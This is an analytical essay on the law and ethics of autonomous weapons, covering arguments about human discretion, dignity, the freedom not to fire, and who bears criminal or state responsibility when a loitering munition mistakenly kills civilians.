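To support the rule against fixing discretion in advance, Lieblich cites a British dispute about subsidies. A 1966 Act provided that a ministry "may" make grants to firms for new industrial equipment. The ministry decided not to pay for any item costing less than £25. The British Oxygen Company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each cost only about £20. The law of war also gives attackers a choice because, as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey*, it permits attacks without requiring them.

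The company took the ministry to court, and the case, *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Reid wrote that an official with a discretionary power must not "shut his ears to an application". But he accepted that a large authority would develop policies as precise as rules, and he had no objection to them if the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

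The company lost on this point and the ministry could keep its £25 limit, so the case doesn't forbid fixed numbers. By Lord Reid's standard, a limit of one civilian death per tank could be an acceptable policy as long as someone was still willing to consider new information. The ministry's officials had considered the company's arguments and could have changed their minds. A tank crew climbing out with their hands up also gives the attacker new information. If a loitering munition can't detect the surrender and no person is watching, it applies its limit without taking that information into account, which Lord Reid ruled out.

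For the same reason, it doesn't help much to reply that weapons make no decisions, as Wood and the Dutch advisers might. Heller (2023) shares their view in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* and concludes that whenever such a weapon kills, a human has decided to kill, even if nobody could have foreseen what the weapon did. Heller may be right about who made the decision, but that person may never have considered the crew with their hands up.

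### Whether war resembles administration

The comparison with government depends partly on a forecast about where armies would use autonomous weapons. *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2014) predicted that advanced armies would use them almost always against armed groups in failing states. According to Heller, both Russia and Ukraine have since used drones that can attack without human intervention, though perhaps always with a person supervising. A Russian unit that attacks a Ukrainian tank column is not governing the soldiers in it. The comparison is more convincing for the residents of a town that the attacker occupies or largely controls.

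Law also works differently in combat. Nasu (2025) distinguishes how armed forces apply humanitarian law, through training and supervision by responsible commanders, from how outside reviewers apply it when they evaluate an operation. The British Oxygen rule against deciding in advance comes from courts that review officials. It may not suit soldiers well, because they comply largely through habits acquired before the battle.

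Ordinary lawful attacks also seem to involve little attention to individuals. An officer who orders artillery fire on a trench doesn't consider the soldiers in it one by one. Even the proportionality rule treats civilians as an expected number of deaths. Weighing that number again for each attack is still a duty, but a smaller one than Lieblich's appeal to respect suggests.

British law has since complicated the analogy. In 2014 a British woman facing execution in Indonesia challenged her government's blanket refusal to pay for lawyers in such cases. The UK Supreme Court held that the rule against fixed policies doesn't cover prerogative powers, which the government holds without any Act of Parliament. Britain sends its forces to war under the prerogative, so the rule might not apply there even in British law. *Fettering the Prerogative* criticises the judgment, arguing that ignoring individual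 circumstances is unfair and leads to poor administration, whatever the source of the power.

Lieblich and Benvenisti have a reply even if the judgment is right. The court reasoned that when Parliament grants a power, it expects officials to consider how to use it, whereas nobody outside the government granted the prerogative. But states imposed Article 57 on their armed forces by treaty, and "constant care" is a duty. In that respect, Article 57 resembles the 1966 Act more than the prerogative. How much discretion "constant care" requires is open to interpretation, and Jensen would let software carry out part of the duty.

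### Soldiers and their orders

Armies also make many decisions for their soldiers in advance. Rules of engagement may require a sentry to fire at any car that drives through a checkpoint without stopping. The philosopher Joseph Raz described orders as reasons to set aside one's own judgment about what to do. If soldiers may carry out decisions that others made in advance, it is hard to see why weapons may not.

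In 1956, Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot villagers who were returning from work, unaware that a curfew had begun. In a passage quoted by Just Security, the judges wrote that a manifestly unlawful order should have a "black flag" flying above it, and that soldiers have no duty to obey such an order. Anyone at Kafr Qasim could see that the villagers were on their way home, and a weapon programmed to fire at anyone outdoors would need some way to recognise this too.

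But the judges' test covers only flagrant illegality, so soldiers don't have to review every order as a court would. Lieblich asks for more when he requires subordinates to exercise discretion up to the last moment. A gun crew that fires at map coordinates may have no say over the target, because an officer elsewhere chose it a few minutes earlier. His argument is more plausible if it requires only that somebody in the chain of command has current information and can still make an exception.

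### The predictability dilemma

A commander who decides whether to launch seems to be such a person. Lieblich replies that if the commander can't predict how the weapon will operate, deciding to launch it is not a proper exercise of discretion. He thinks this is the more likely case, and that automation bias makes it worse. But if the commander can foresee exactly how the weapon will operate, he argues, it must be too simple to meet the law's complex standards.

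Lieblich also considers two ways to avoid fixing discretion in advance. Someone might be able to adjust the weapon up to the last minute, but then it may not be autonomous at all. Designers could instead program it to freeze in situations that are too complex for it, but he objects that recognising such a situation itself requires discretion.

The dilemma is convincing for weapons used around the town. A commander can easily predict what a weapon will do if it strikes every warm object of a certain size, including that it will strike tractors. Software that might distinguish a van carrying ammunition from one carrying children would have to be far more complex, and nobody would know its error rate in that town on that day.

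The argument is less convincing for narrow tasks, because the complexity of the legal judgement depends on the target and the place. A weapon might, for example, search the open sea for the radar signals that warships use to aim their guns and missiles. Merchant ships have navigation radar but normally no targeting radar, so a simple target profile may be enough. The commander can't foresee whether the weapon will hit a ship, or which one, but has good reason to expect that any ship it hits will be a lawful target. *Double Elevation* describes an American anti-ship missile that can plot its own course to a target chosen beforehand, which leaves even less to predict.

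Lieblich also asks too much when he requires the commander to foresee the "exact manner" in which a weapon operates, since no commander can foresee exactly what a platoon will do. It should be enough to know the range of things the weapon might do and to have good reason to think that all of them would be lawful. Lieblich replies that surroundings as simple as the open sea are rare in modern conflicts. Even if he is right, that is a reason to use these weapons rarely, and the dilemma still doesn't arise on the open sea.

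### What current AI does to the premise

Lieblich's conclusion holds only as long as machines lack true discretion, which he connects with human-like metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. In 2016, Lieblich and Benvenisti expected machines to lack it "at least in the foreseeable future". Lieblich described pre-programmed algorithms, a description that doesn't fit today's large language models well. Given the munition's pictures, the commander's plan and the latest radio messages, such a model could take into account that the enemy had abandoned the bridge, even though no programmer had written a rule about bridges. It can also give reasons, point out what it doesn't know and revise its answer when it receives a new fact. Schieman points to self-driving cars, which appear to be getting better at coping with unpredictable roads.

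This weakens the argument from better decisions, because a system that responds to new facts does much of what the rule against fixed discretion is meant to do. Testing would have to show whether it does so reliably in combat. Software can greatly overestimate its own accuracy, as the Air Force targeting algorithm did, though that system was much simpler. The most capable models also run in data centres, so a munition that lost its radio link would have to rely on a much smaller model.

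Better models could weaken the argument from respect if respect requires only that something, human or not, give real attention to a person's situation, because a capable machine might eventually do that. If the attention must come from a human being, technical progress would not affect the argument. But the objection would then no longer be that machines lack discretion, and Lieblich and Benvenisti would need a further argument, perhaps from human dignity.

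A machine with true discretion would probably be harder to predict than today's munitions. That might matter less than the dilemma suggests, since commanders already rely on soldiers whose decisions they can't predict.

### Enemy soldiers

In the example at sea, the people aboard the warship are enemy sailors. If the attacking state owes them no consideration as individuals, it doesn't matter that the weapon can't give them any. Under the traditional reading of the law, soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, so there is little else to consider. Lieblich replies that the usual moral justification for attacking them is that they pose a threat. The law protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so someone has to judge whether a soldier has done so or is that badly wounded.

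*Double Elevation* gives the Super aEgis II as an example of a weapon for which this would matter. This South Korean gun turret uses thermal imaging to detect people up to three kilometres away. It can operate fully automatically, but in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas its users kept a person in the loop. There are few civilians in the zone, but a soldier walking south might be attacking or trying to defect, and his body heat would be the same either way.

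Lieblich also refers to a debate about capturing enemies instead of killing them. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court held that the armed forces must, when possible, arrest civilians who take part in fighting. Some scholars want a similar duty towards soldiers, while others reject it, and Lieblich accepts that it may not yet be law. This is the weakest part of his argument, because existing law lets attackers presume that an enemy soldier is a threat, and that presumption is a judgement states made in advance. The argument is much stronger for soldiers who surrender or are wounded, because the law already makes exceptions for them.

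### The time between decision and impact

Lieblich accepts that nobody can recall a bullet or a shell, but he thinks little is likely to change during its flight, whereas an autonomous weapon may act alone for a long time. Landmines can remain active even longer, and he suggests that they may be indiscriminate for the same reason. But he thinks commanders at least know that a mine is "dumb" and will restrict its use accordingly, whereas they may be tempted to leave the thinking to a weapon that seems sophisticated.

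If the objection rests on the time between a person's decision and the strike, it grows stronger as that time increases. A cruise missile fired at a bridge 800 kilometres away may fly for about an hour, while a loitering munition might search a stretch of road for only five minutes. More could change during the missile's flight, even though a person chose its target. Lieblich concludes that humans should make the final targeting decision whenever lives are at stake, but his answer about shells supports a weaker requirement, that a person decide close enough to the strike that nothing important is likely to change in between.

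A limit that designers set years before the attack can't meet even this weaker requirement, so the argument is strong against settling everything at the design stage. It is much weaker against a commander who has just studied the road, knows how the munition fails, chooses a limit for this attack and allows a five-minute search. The two-hour search around the town falls in between. The commander has considered the case once, but there may be nobody able to respond to anything new for the rest of the two hours. A working radio link, and someone watching with the authority to recall the munition, would largely meet Lord Reid's condition.

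## Human dignity and the freedom not to fire

With a working radio link, someone could recall the loitering munition if a tank crew surrendered, but often no such reason to call off an attack arises. A weapon might search for enemy soldiers, find one in uniform with no civilians nearby, and kill him at once. The law allows this, and no new information would have changed that. Some philosophers and lawyers think the attacker may still have done wrong, either because nobody considered the soldier before he died or because nobody could have chosen to spare him.

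Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, raised the subject at the United Nations in 2013 as its expert on unlawful killings. In his report that year, he accepted that states might be obliged to use machines that complied with the law better than people did. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates whether machines can hit the right targets from whether they should hold the power of life and death even if they can. By then he held that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if it would save many lives.

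### Who has to consider the target

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that justice depends on human judgement and can't be handed over to an automated process. Heyns restates this as an argument about delegation. People can't delegate a power they don't have, and they have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they can't pass that authority to a machine. He compares this with the courts, where he thinks we would not accept justice from a computer even if lawyers couldn't tell its rulings from a judge's. He admits that a court, unlike a soldier, isn't responding to an emergency.

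Heyns also objects that whoever develops an autonomous weapon decides in advance to kill people in hypothetical situations. He likens this to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature sentences people before anyone has heard their cases. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he adds that the target becomes an object to destroy and cannot make an appeal, "futile or not", to the enemy's humanity.

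These statements don't all require the same thing. In a 2016 chapter, which Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that each use of force requires a human being to "decide afresh", which means that someone who knows there is a particular person to kill must decide at each engagement. A year later he asked only for human deliberation somewhere in the process, not necessarily for every release of force. He wrote that somebody must "sign off" on the conclusion that force is really necessary, as far as possible in the particular case.

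An informed commander might do that at activation. Heyns says that an operator who sends a weapon to a place without civilians has already made the decision about distinction, and Heyns doubts that such cases involve full autonomy. But he says that a person who activates a fully autonomous weapon can't know all the circumstances in which it will strike. On this version, a five-minute search of a road that the commander has just studied might be acceptable, but a two-hour search around the town probably wouldn't be.

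It is less clear what Asaro's argument requires. If the commander has to think only about the operation as a whole, a decision at activation is enough, and the commander has delegated nothing that matters. The comparison with courts suggests a stricter reading, because a judge has to hear the case of the person on trial. Neither Asaro nor Heyns could accept control at the design stage alone, since designers never have a particular case to consider.

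### Shells, bombs and torpedoes

If dignity requires attackers to consider each person they kill, attackers have long violated it. Heller gives many examples. When a helicopter drops a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, on a sonar contact, the torpedo goes after any submarine within range. Infantry use barrage fire to fill an area without aiming at anyone in it. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see anyone's face. In "signature strikes", American drone crews have attacked groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern, without knowing who the men were.

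Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, makes the same objection using the example of a mortar. He distinguishes a programmer's "macro-choice" to attack enemy soldiers from the weapon's "micro-choice" of one soldier over another. Someone who fires a mortar at enemy positions also makes only the macro-choice, and chance determines who dies, as it often does in war. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them do.

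That choice is a little too stark, because someone could hold that shelling already shows less respect for its victims than aimed fire does, and that armies shouldn't go further in that direction. The mortar crew also usually has a reason to think enemy soldiers are in that trench now, whereas a commander who sends a weapon to search a wide area may have nobody in mind. But this is a difference of degree, and it shrinks as the search gets shorter and the area smaller.

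States limit how soldiers may attack one another. They have banned blinding lasers, for example, although a soldier may lawfully shoot the same enemy dead. Leveringhaus takes this as a sign that even lawful targets deserve some protection, but he doubts that an ordinary explosive becomes cruel because a machine delivers it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

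### What the victim might prefer

The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen uses data on drone killings in Yemen to argue that people suffer more when machines target them. Heller replies that the data concern remotely piloted drones. Someone under a falling bomb can't tell whether a person or a program released it, so the data can't show a special fear of autonomy.

Heller thinks a victim might prefer to be killed by an autonomous weapon. The weapon may kill quickly, whereas a badly aimed bullet can leave a person bleeding for hours. It also wouldn't choose its victims out of racial hatred unless someone had programmed it to. Heller cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests it could be worse to be killed by someone who could take pity on you and doesn't.

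However, a preference doesn't show that an attacker has respected someone. A prisoner might prefer a quick execution without trial to a slow one after a fair trial, but executing him without trial would still wrong him. The preference counts for more when the choice of weapon affects who dies. A villager living beside a barracks would presumably want the attacker to use the weapon least likely to hit her house, and it would be strange to refuse her this out of respect for her dignity.

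### Heller's real soldiers

Heller's main complaint is that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. Many real soldiers, he argues, give little thought to the lives they take, especially in a firefight, where most simply want to survive. He also cites studies in which drone crews had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat, as a sign that killing from a distance burdens people less. In Heller's view, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat once the weapon complies with the law there at least as well as human soldiers do. That may happen fairly soon at sea and in the air, and perhaps never in dense cities.

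Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that Heller treats human soldiers as irredeemably flawed. They also doubt that programming a weapon beforehand is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that they never explain why a decision in the moment would make war less violent. *Crimes of Dispassion* contains one possible explanation, an old worry of Norbert Wiener and Günther Anders that systematic killing without emotion leads to more violence. That is a prediction about consequences, so evidence could in principle confirm or refute it.

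Heller's point about real soldiers is strong against the claim that people in combat decide well, but weaker against an argument about dignity. A defendant has a right to a judge even if the judge is tired and often wrong, and a soldier could likewise be entitled to someone's attention even if that person might use it badly. Heller concedes that nobody can refute the dignity argument, only accept or reject its premises. He rejects them because they would forbid a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians.

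He also wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from M.L. Cummings. Before the weapon starts looking for targets, people would choose a lawful type of target and make sure the weapon can complete the mission. They would have more time and be under less stress than an operator during an attack. People would do all their work at the design stage and at activation, and none at engagement.

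### The freedom not to fire

The law of war permits attacks on enemy soldiers but doesn't require them, so holding fire is always an option. Leveringhaus built an argument on this in a 2016 book, and later summarized it by saying that the important human ability is the ability to refuse. Soldiers have often held fire even when ordered to shoot. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a person to attack, it will carry out its programming, and nobody can revise the decision to kill.

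Leveringhaus argues that pity or mercy can make it better to spare someone whom one is entitled to kill, without claiming that enemy soldiers have a right to live. His argument is therefore easier to accept than the one from dignity, but also easier to outweigh. He would accept the loss of human agency if autonomous weapons saved a great many lives, though he thinks their defenders have to prove that they would.

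Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey the law at least as well as people do. They still object that these weapons remove human choice, whatever the motive behind that choice. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made well known. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot at "Fascists", but he saw the man holding up his trousers as a fellow creature and didn't fire.

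Shany and Shereshevsky emphasize that Orwell could depart from his role, even on a whim. This freedom lets soldiers partly shape their own lives, and it lets their targets hope that their fate is not yet settled. Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that autonomous weapons could use all the force the law permits, all the time, against every lawful target, whereas people use only some of it.

Whether the warning about scale holds depends on how armies configure the weapons. A weapon uses as much force as its settings allow, and a commander can set it well below the legal limit. The warning is still reasonable. Armies leave many lawful targets alone because their soldiers are tired, busy or short of ammunition, and a large supply of cheap autonomous weapons would remove some of those reasons.

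### Three soldiers by a river

Suppose the weapon that hunts soldiers is searching a riverbank behind enemy lines and finds three men. One is asleep in his uniform. Another is washing in the river, with his uniform and rifle on the bank. The third has abandoned his rifle and is walking home.

Soldiers remain lawful targets while they sleep or wash. Heller points out that the law mostly goes by visible behaviour, not intention, so a soldier who wants to surrender hasn't done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. By the same reasoning, a deserter remains a lawful target until he surrenders. A weapon that looks for uniforms would kill the sleeping soldier and the deserter. It might miss the soldier who is washing, but only because its target profile doesn't cover soldiers out of uniform.

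A person watching on a screen could spare any of them. The reason for sparing the sleeper and the bather would mostly be pity, since both will probably be fighting again by noon. There is also a military reason to spare the deserter. His army has just lost a soldier without a fight, and if word spreads that deserters are killed on the way home, others may decide to stay and fight. Even a commander with no interest in mercy might therefore want somebody to notice him. But the watcher could easily misread the scene, because an unarmed man walking to the rear may be carrying a message, as Orwell thought the man with the trousers probably was.

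The commander can't make these choices at activation without knowing about the three men. At most, the commander can set the weapon not to attack certain kinds of people.

### Programming restraint

Designers could build in some rules of that sort. The weapon might ignore anyone who is lying still, or anyone who is unarmed and moving away from the front. Such rules would have drawbacks, because snipers also lie still, and an enemy who learned the rules would send unarmed men to fetch ammunition. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon designed not to fire in some cases where the law permits force would weaken part of their case. They see few signs that states plan to build one, and they note that a machine that imitated human mercy might also imitate fear and revenge.

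They are less sure that programmed restraint would restore agency, because the weapon would still be following a script. Suppose the designers made the weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random. Nobody could know a soldier's fate in advance, and every soldier could hope, but hardly anyone would think this restored his dignity. So an open outcome isn't enough, and a person has to make the choice. But if that person may choose on a whim, without considering the soldier, it isn't obvious what the soldier gains over random selection.

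The argument is more convincing if the freedom not to fire matters because it lets someone respond to the person in view. This version is closer to Leveringhaus's view and brings the argument back towards Heyns's, but technical progress could more easily undermine it. AI models already refuse some instructions in situations their makers never listed, so a weapon that sometimes recognised a reason to hold fire is at least imaginable.

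### Mercy and cruelty

A soldier who is free to spare an enemy can usually also murder a civilian. The law forbids this, but Heller thinks soldiers are far more likely to carry out an illegal order to kill than to refuse it. He cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Anyone who counts the freedom not to fire in favour of human soldiers also has to count these killings against them.

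But designers can limit the operator to vetoing attacks on targets that the software has found. The operator could then spare the man in the river but couldn't turn the weapon on a village. Designers could also add legal prohibitions like those in Arkin's ethical governor, and some roboticists whom Heller cites think commanders could be prevented from overriding them. Together these measures would allow most acts of mercy and prevent much of the cruelty, though an operator could still spare soldiers of one ethnic group and let the others die.

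Prohibitions programmed into autonomous weapons also offer little protection against a cruel government. An army that orders a massacre needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. If it uses autonomous weapons, it needs only the people who control the software, and they could remove the prohibitions first.

### What commanders want

Many commanders would rather their soldiers didn't decline to fire. At Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed that he was exposed to their fire. They argued about whether to shoot him and then scared him away. Their sergeant told them they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

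Heller largely sides with the sergeant. The German would go on fighting and, for all the soldiers knew, might later murder prisoners. If enough soldiers hold fire, their side loses, which is bad if it is defending itself against aggression. Leveringhaus thinks mercy is unlikely to stop an army from functioning. Heller agrees only if mercy stays rare, and he cites figures from Vietnam that put the share of soldiers who fired at the enemy at about 90 per cent. The freedom not to fire may therefore save few lives, but that matters less to Shany and Shereshevsky, who value the possibility itself.

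The sergeant's view also raises the question of who holds this freedom. The law of war leaves the choice of whether to fire to the warring party, but an army can order its soldiers to fire and punish those who refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky say the choice belongs to the soldier and to others in the chain of command. A commander who decides not to launch, or who excludes the riverbank from the search, has used the freedom the law grants. So the part of their argument based on the structure of the law requires only a human decision at activation.

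The part about agency requires a decision at each engagement. Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as a person's ability to intervene while the weapon is engaging a target, and they deliberately exclude earlier decisions. But they require only the formal ability to say no, so an operator who accepts whatever the software recommends still meets their definition. An operator who presses "approve" without looking does very little for the sleeping soldier. Heyns would reject that operator because nobody has applied their mind, though he might accept a careful commander who never sees the soldier.

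### When nobody is inside

Heyns limits his argument to force against human beings. If Phalanx shoots down a missile, or an autonomous weapon destroys an empty drone over the sea, there is nobody whose dignity it could violate or whose life could be spared. In such cases, neither the argument from dignity nor the argument from the freedom not to fire gives a reason to want more than good design.

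But many weapons aimed at objects also kill people. The loitering munition targets armoured vehicles, most of which have crews. Its software detects the shape of a tank but nothing about the crew, so they receive even less consideration than the soldiers by the river. Heyns also includes people whom an attack kills incidentally. The exception therefore covers only objects with nobody in or near them, and a commander may have to check this before launch.

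### The commander who never sees the target

The stricter versions of both arguments, usually directed at machines, apply equally to a conscientious commander. A commander who has just studied the road and allows a five-minute search hasn't made a separate decision about the soldier the weapon kills, and can't spare him without a radio link. In this respect the commander is in the same position as a programmer who finished work years earlier. Anyone who uses these versions to reject control at the design stage has to reject control at activation too.

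They would also have to reject the Mark 46 torpedo, and probably Harpy if people operate the radar. Leveringhaus accepts something like this, writing that many established weapons may be more problematic than people commonly assume. He still distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, because even in a high-altitude bomber somebody has to decide whether to push the button over the target.

Shany and Shereshevsky would let a state give up human choice at engagement if it could make a strong case that the weapon would improve compliance with the law enough to make up for the loss. They suggest that states make this case in the weapons review, which would mean deciding at the design stage whether anyone will later be able to hold fire.

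## Who is responsible when the decisions were made at design

When officials settle questions of human control at the weapons review and an attack later goes wrong, the important decisions may date from years earlier, in peacetime. Blame normally depends on what people knew and what they could have changed. Designers can change almost everything about a weapon but know almost nothing about a particular attack, and the people present at the attack know much more about it than the designers did but can change much less.

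Suppose the loitering munition, 70 minutes into its search around the town, dives on a tractor with a trailer and kills nine farm workers. Four years earlier, before the war, a programmer trained its software mostly on pictures of tanks in open desert and set the threshold for attack. In testing, the company found that the software mistook one tractor in fifty for a tank, and the manual includes this figure. A government lawyer approved the munition for open country only. The commander used it around the town anyway, because nothing else was available that morning. An operator had a radio link and an abort button, and saw a small grey picture of the tractor for four seconds.

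### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The obvious charge is the war crime of attacking civilians. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, lists the elements of this crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The accused must have directed an attack at civilians and intended to target them. The attack must also have been part of an armed conflict, and the accused must have known the facts that established that the conflict existed. Nobody in the example meant to attack farm workers, so this charge would probably fail whoever was accused.

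A charge of wilful killing or murder, which are also war crimes, is more promising because the accused need not have wanted anyone to die. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that the accused knew the facts that gave the victims protected status and knew that death "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Katanga* case, the ICC's judges took that phrase to mean virtual certainty.

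According to the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs, most scholars read Article 30 of the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, although the ICC's case law is not entirely consistent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, and the council says that every national legal system has some version of it. The same person might therefore be found guilty in a national court but not at the ICC. Negligence, which means overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, is not enough for most war crimes at the ICC or at tribunals like the one for the former Yugoslavia.

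Whether a death was a risk or a virtual certainty can depend on facts that nobody has until deployment. If the munition finds no tank, inspects *k* tractors and makes independent mistakes at the manual's rate of 2 per cent, the chance that it attacks a tractor is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. This is 2 per cent for one tractor, about 64 per cent for 50 and about 98 per cent for 200. The programmer knew the error rate but not *k*. A commander who knew that 200 tractors were out for the harvest would have known both and could have calculated the risk, though it is unclear whether a court would accept the calculation as proof of knowledge.

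### The programmer and the company

The programmer knew that the software had seen few tractors and could have added pictures or raised the threshold. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, two lawyers who studied developers' liability in 2014, wrote that highly autonomous weapons may displace soldiers from their traditional roles, which may make soldiers and commanders harder to hold accountable. Rethinking SLIC, an academic project on international crimes, quotes this passage. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024) reports that McFarland and McCormack also thought developers can control a weapon's specific behaviour and effects. Developers are therefore the natural people to examine next, but a prosecutor would face three obstacles.

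- **The link to a war.** A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict, and the programmer finished before there was one. Bo replies that programmers sometimes write or upgrade software during a conflict, and that their control arguably continues until its effects appear on the battlefield. The first reply works well for companies that retrain software every few weeks for a current war. The second asks a court to treat work that ended four years ago as if it were still going on.
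- **Causation.** Without the programmer, the strike would not have happened, but the same is true of whoever delivered the munition to the front. Bo would therefore count only risks that programmers could foresee and that fell within their own duties. Confusing tractors with tanks would probably qualify. An error by an outside firm that labelled the pictures might not, nor might a new enemy tactic.
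- **The mental element.** The programmer wanted the munition to hit tanks and knew nothing about this town. A charge of aiding a crime would not help, because the Rome Statute requires that the helper act for the purpose of facilitating it.

A programmer who deliberately made the munition attack tractors would be much easier to convict. But ordinary carelessness would not make the programmer a war criminal, even if it caused all nine deaths.

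The company knew its test results and could have paid for more tests near towns. It could also have built in a lock that restricted the munition to open country. International criminal tribunals generally try only human beings, as Crootof (2016) notes in *War Torts*, so the workers' families would have to sue the company in a national court that had jurisdiction, and they would need some way to enforce its judgment.

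American law also protects military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court barred design-defect claims against a contractor if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The company in the example printed the error rate in the manual, which would help its defence. If it had hidden the test results, it could lose this protection.

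### The reviewing official

The government lawyer knew the test results and could have refused approval or demanded more trials. Since the lawyer approved the munition only for open country, he or she deserves little blame. A lawyer who approved it for use everywhere without reading the tests would deserve much more, but it is doubtful that even this would be a crime.

The duty to review weapons falls on states. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who suggests that individual reviewers could be criminally responsible if the duty also applies to them. It is far from certain that it does, but Corn's proposal to punish officials for inadequate checks would remove the doubt.

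Crootof objects that this amounts to punishing negligence. She argues that fatal accidents are common in war, and if every careless one were a war crime, every commander would be a war criminal. Prosecutors would then bring charges for political reasons or not at all. This is a good reason not to prosecute soldiers for mistakes under fire, but a less persuasive reason not to prosecute a reviewer who had months to read a test report and didn't open it.

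### The commander

The commander had the manual, the lawyer's restriction and a map of the town, and could have shortened the search, moved the search square or called it off. McDougall thinks there would be a good chance of convicting someone who sent a weapon into a densely populated area knowing that it could not reliably tell who was fighting. The Dutch advisers add that commanders who used a weapon in a kind of situation it was not developed for would normally be accepting a substantial risk. Accepting such a risk is reckless, so the case would be fairly strong in a national court. The ICC generally requires more than recklessness, so the case there might depend on how many tractors were in the area.

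Command responsibility is the doctrine that makes superiors answer for subordinates' crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would struggle to apply it to an autonomous weapon, because a munition can't commit a crime or be punished. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes applying the doctrine to commanders who deploy weapons with serious, foreseeable defects, but concedes that it was made for human hierarchies.

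But if the company hid its test results and promised in the manual that the software worked everywhere, the same order to launch would be an honest mistake, and the commander would be very unlikely to be convicted. How much a commander can be blamed for therefore depends on what the designers disclosed.

### The operator

The operator knew only what the grey picture showed and could only choose whether to press the button. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) discusses an almost identical case, in which a weapon programmed to attack a tank hits a bus full of civilians and its operator fails to stop it. The post also discusses whether it matters if the operator missed the danger or saw it and let the attack continue. The difference matters a great deal morally, but even an operator who saw the danger may be hard to convict, because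 the law on war crimes has gaps where someone merely fails to act.

An operator who mistook the tractor for a tank could plead a mistake of fact, which is a defence if it rules out the required intent or knowledge. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, Bo (2021) would interpret the crime of attacking civilians to include recklessness. But she concludes that even this would not cover most cases where people and machines work together, because the machine changes what people notice and think about. Someone who trusts the software may never consciously accept a risk.

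### The state

Between them, the state's officials knew nearly everything. One office had the tests, another had the lawyer's restriction, and somebody in the army presumably knew about the harvest. The state could also have changed nearly everything, from the contract to the launch order. It is responsible for violations by its armed forces, and McDougall points out that nobody has to prove it intended them.

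The families would still have to show a violation, such as a failure to take feasible precautions. The Dutch advisers cite a similar case: a claims commission held Eritrea responsible for bombing Mekele airport in Ethiopia because it had used "utterly inexperienced" pilots. An army that uses a munition somewhere its lawyer has not approved is arguably no more careful than Eritrea was.

The state is therefore the easiest to hold legally responsible, but the families may get little from this. Claims under international law are traditionally between states, and a government might not bring one on behalf of nine farm workers. If the families sue in a national court, the state may claim immunity and keep the training data secret.

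### Sparrow's argument

*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who used it for autonomous machines in 2004. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers can't fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does, because they can't predict its choices and may have told the buyer so.
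3. Commanders can't either, because their orders don't determine which targets it chooses.
4. The weapon can't, because punishing a machine makes no sense.
5. Nobody else is left, so armies should not use such weapons.

The third premise fits the munition badly. The commander couldn't know which vehicle it would hit, but did know what it would look for, where, and how often it made mistakes. On this basis, the Dutch advisers describe a "shift" in accountability rather than a gap, because responsibility moves to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon and possibly to the person who activates it. They add that a long interval before the strike, or a complicated weapon, is a reason for more restraint, not an excuse.

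In 2015 they were confident that this would hold for ten years, and that period has now ended. They thought a true gap could open later if weapons adapted to their surroundings and attacked targets no human had anticipated, but they considered this unlikely for decades. Software that can respond to situations its makers never listed makes that forecast less reliable. Sparrow had such machines in mind, and his third premise is much more plausible for them.

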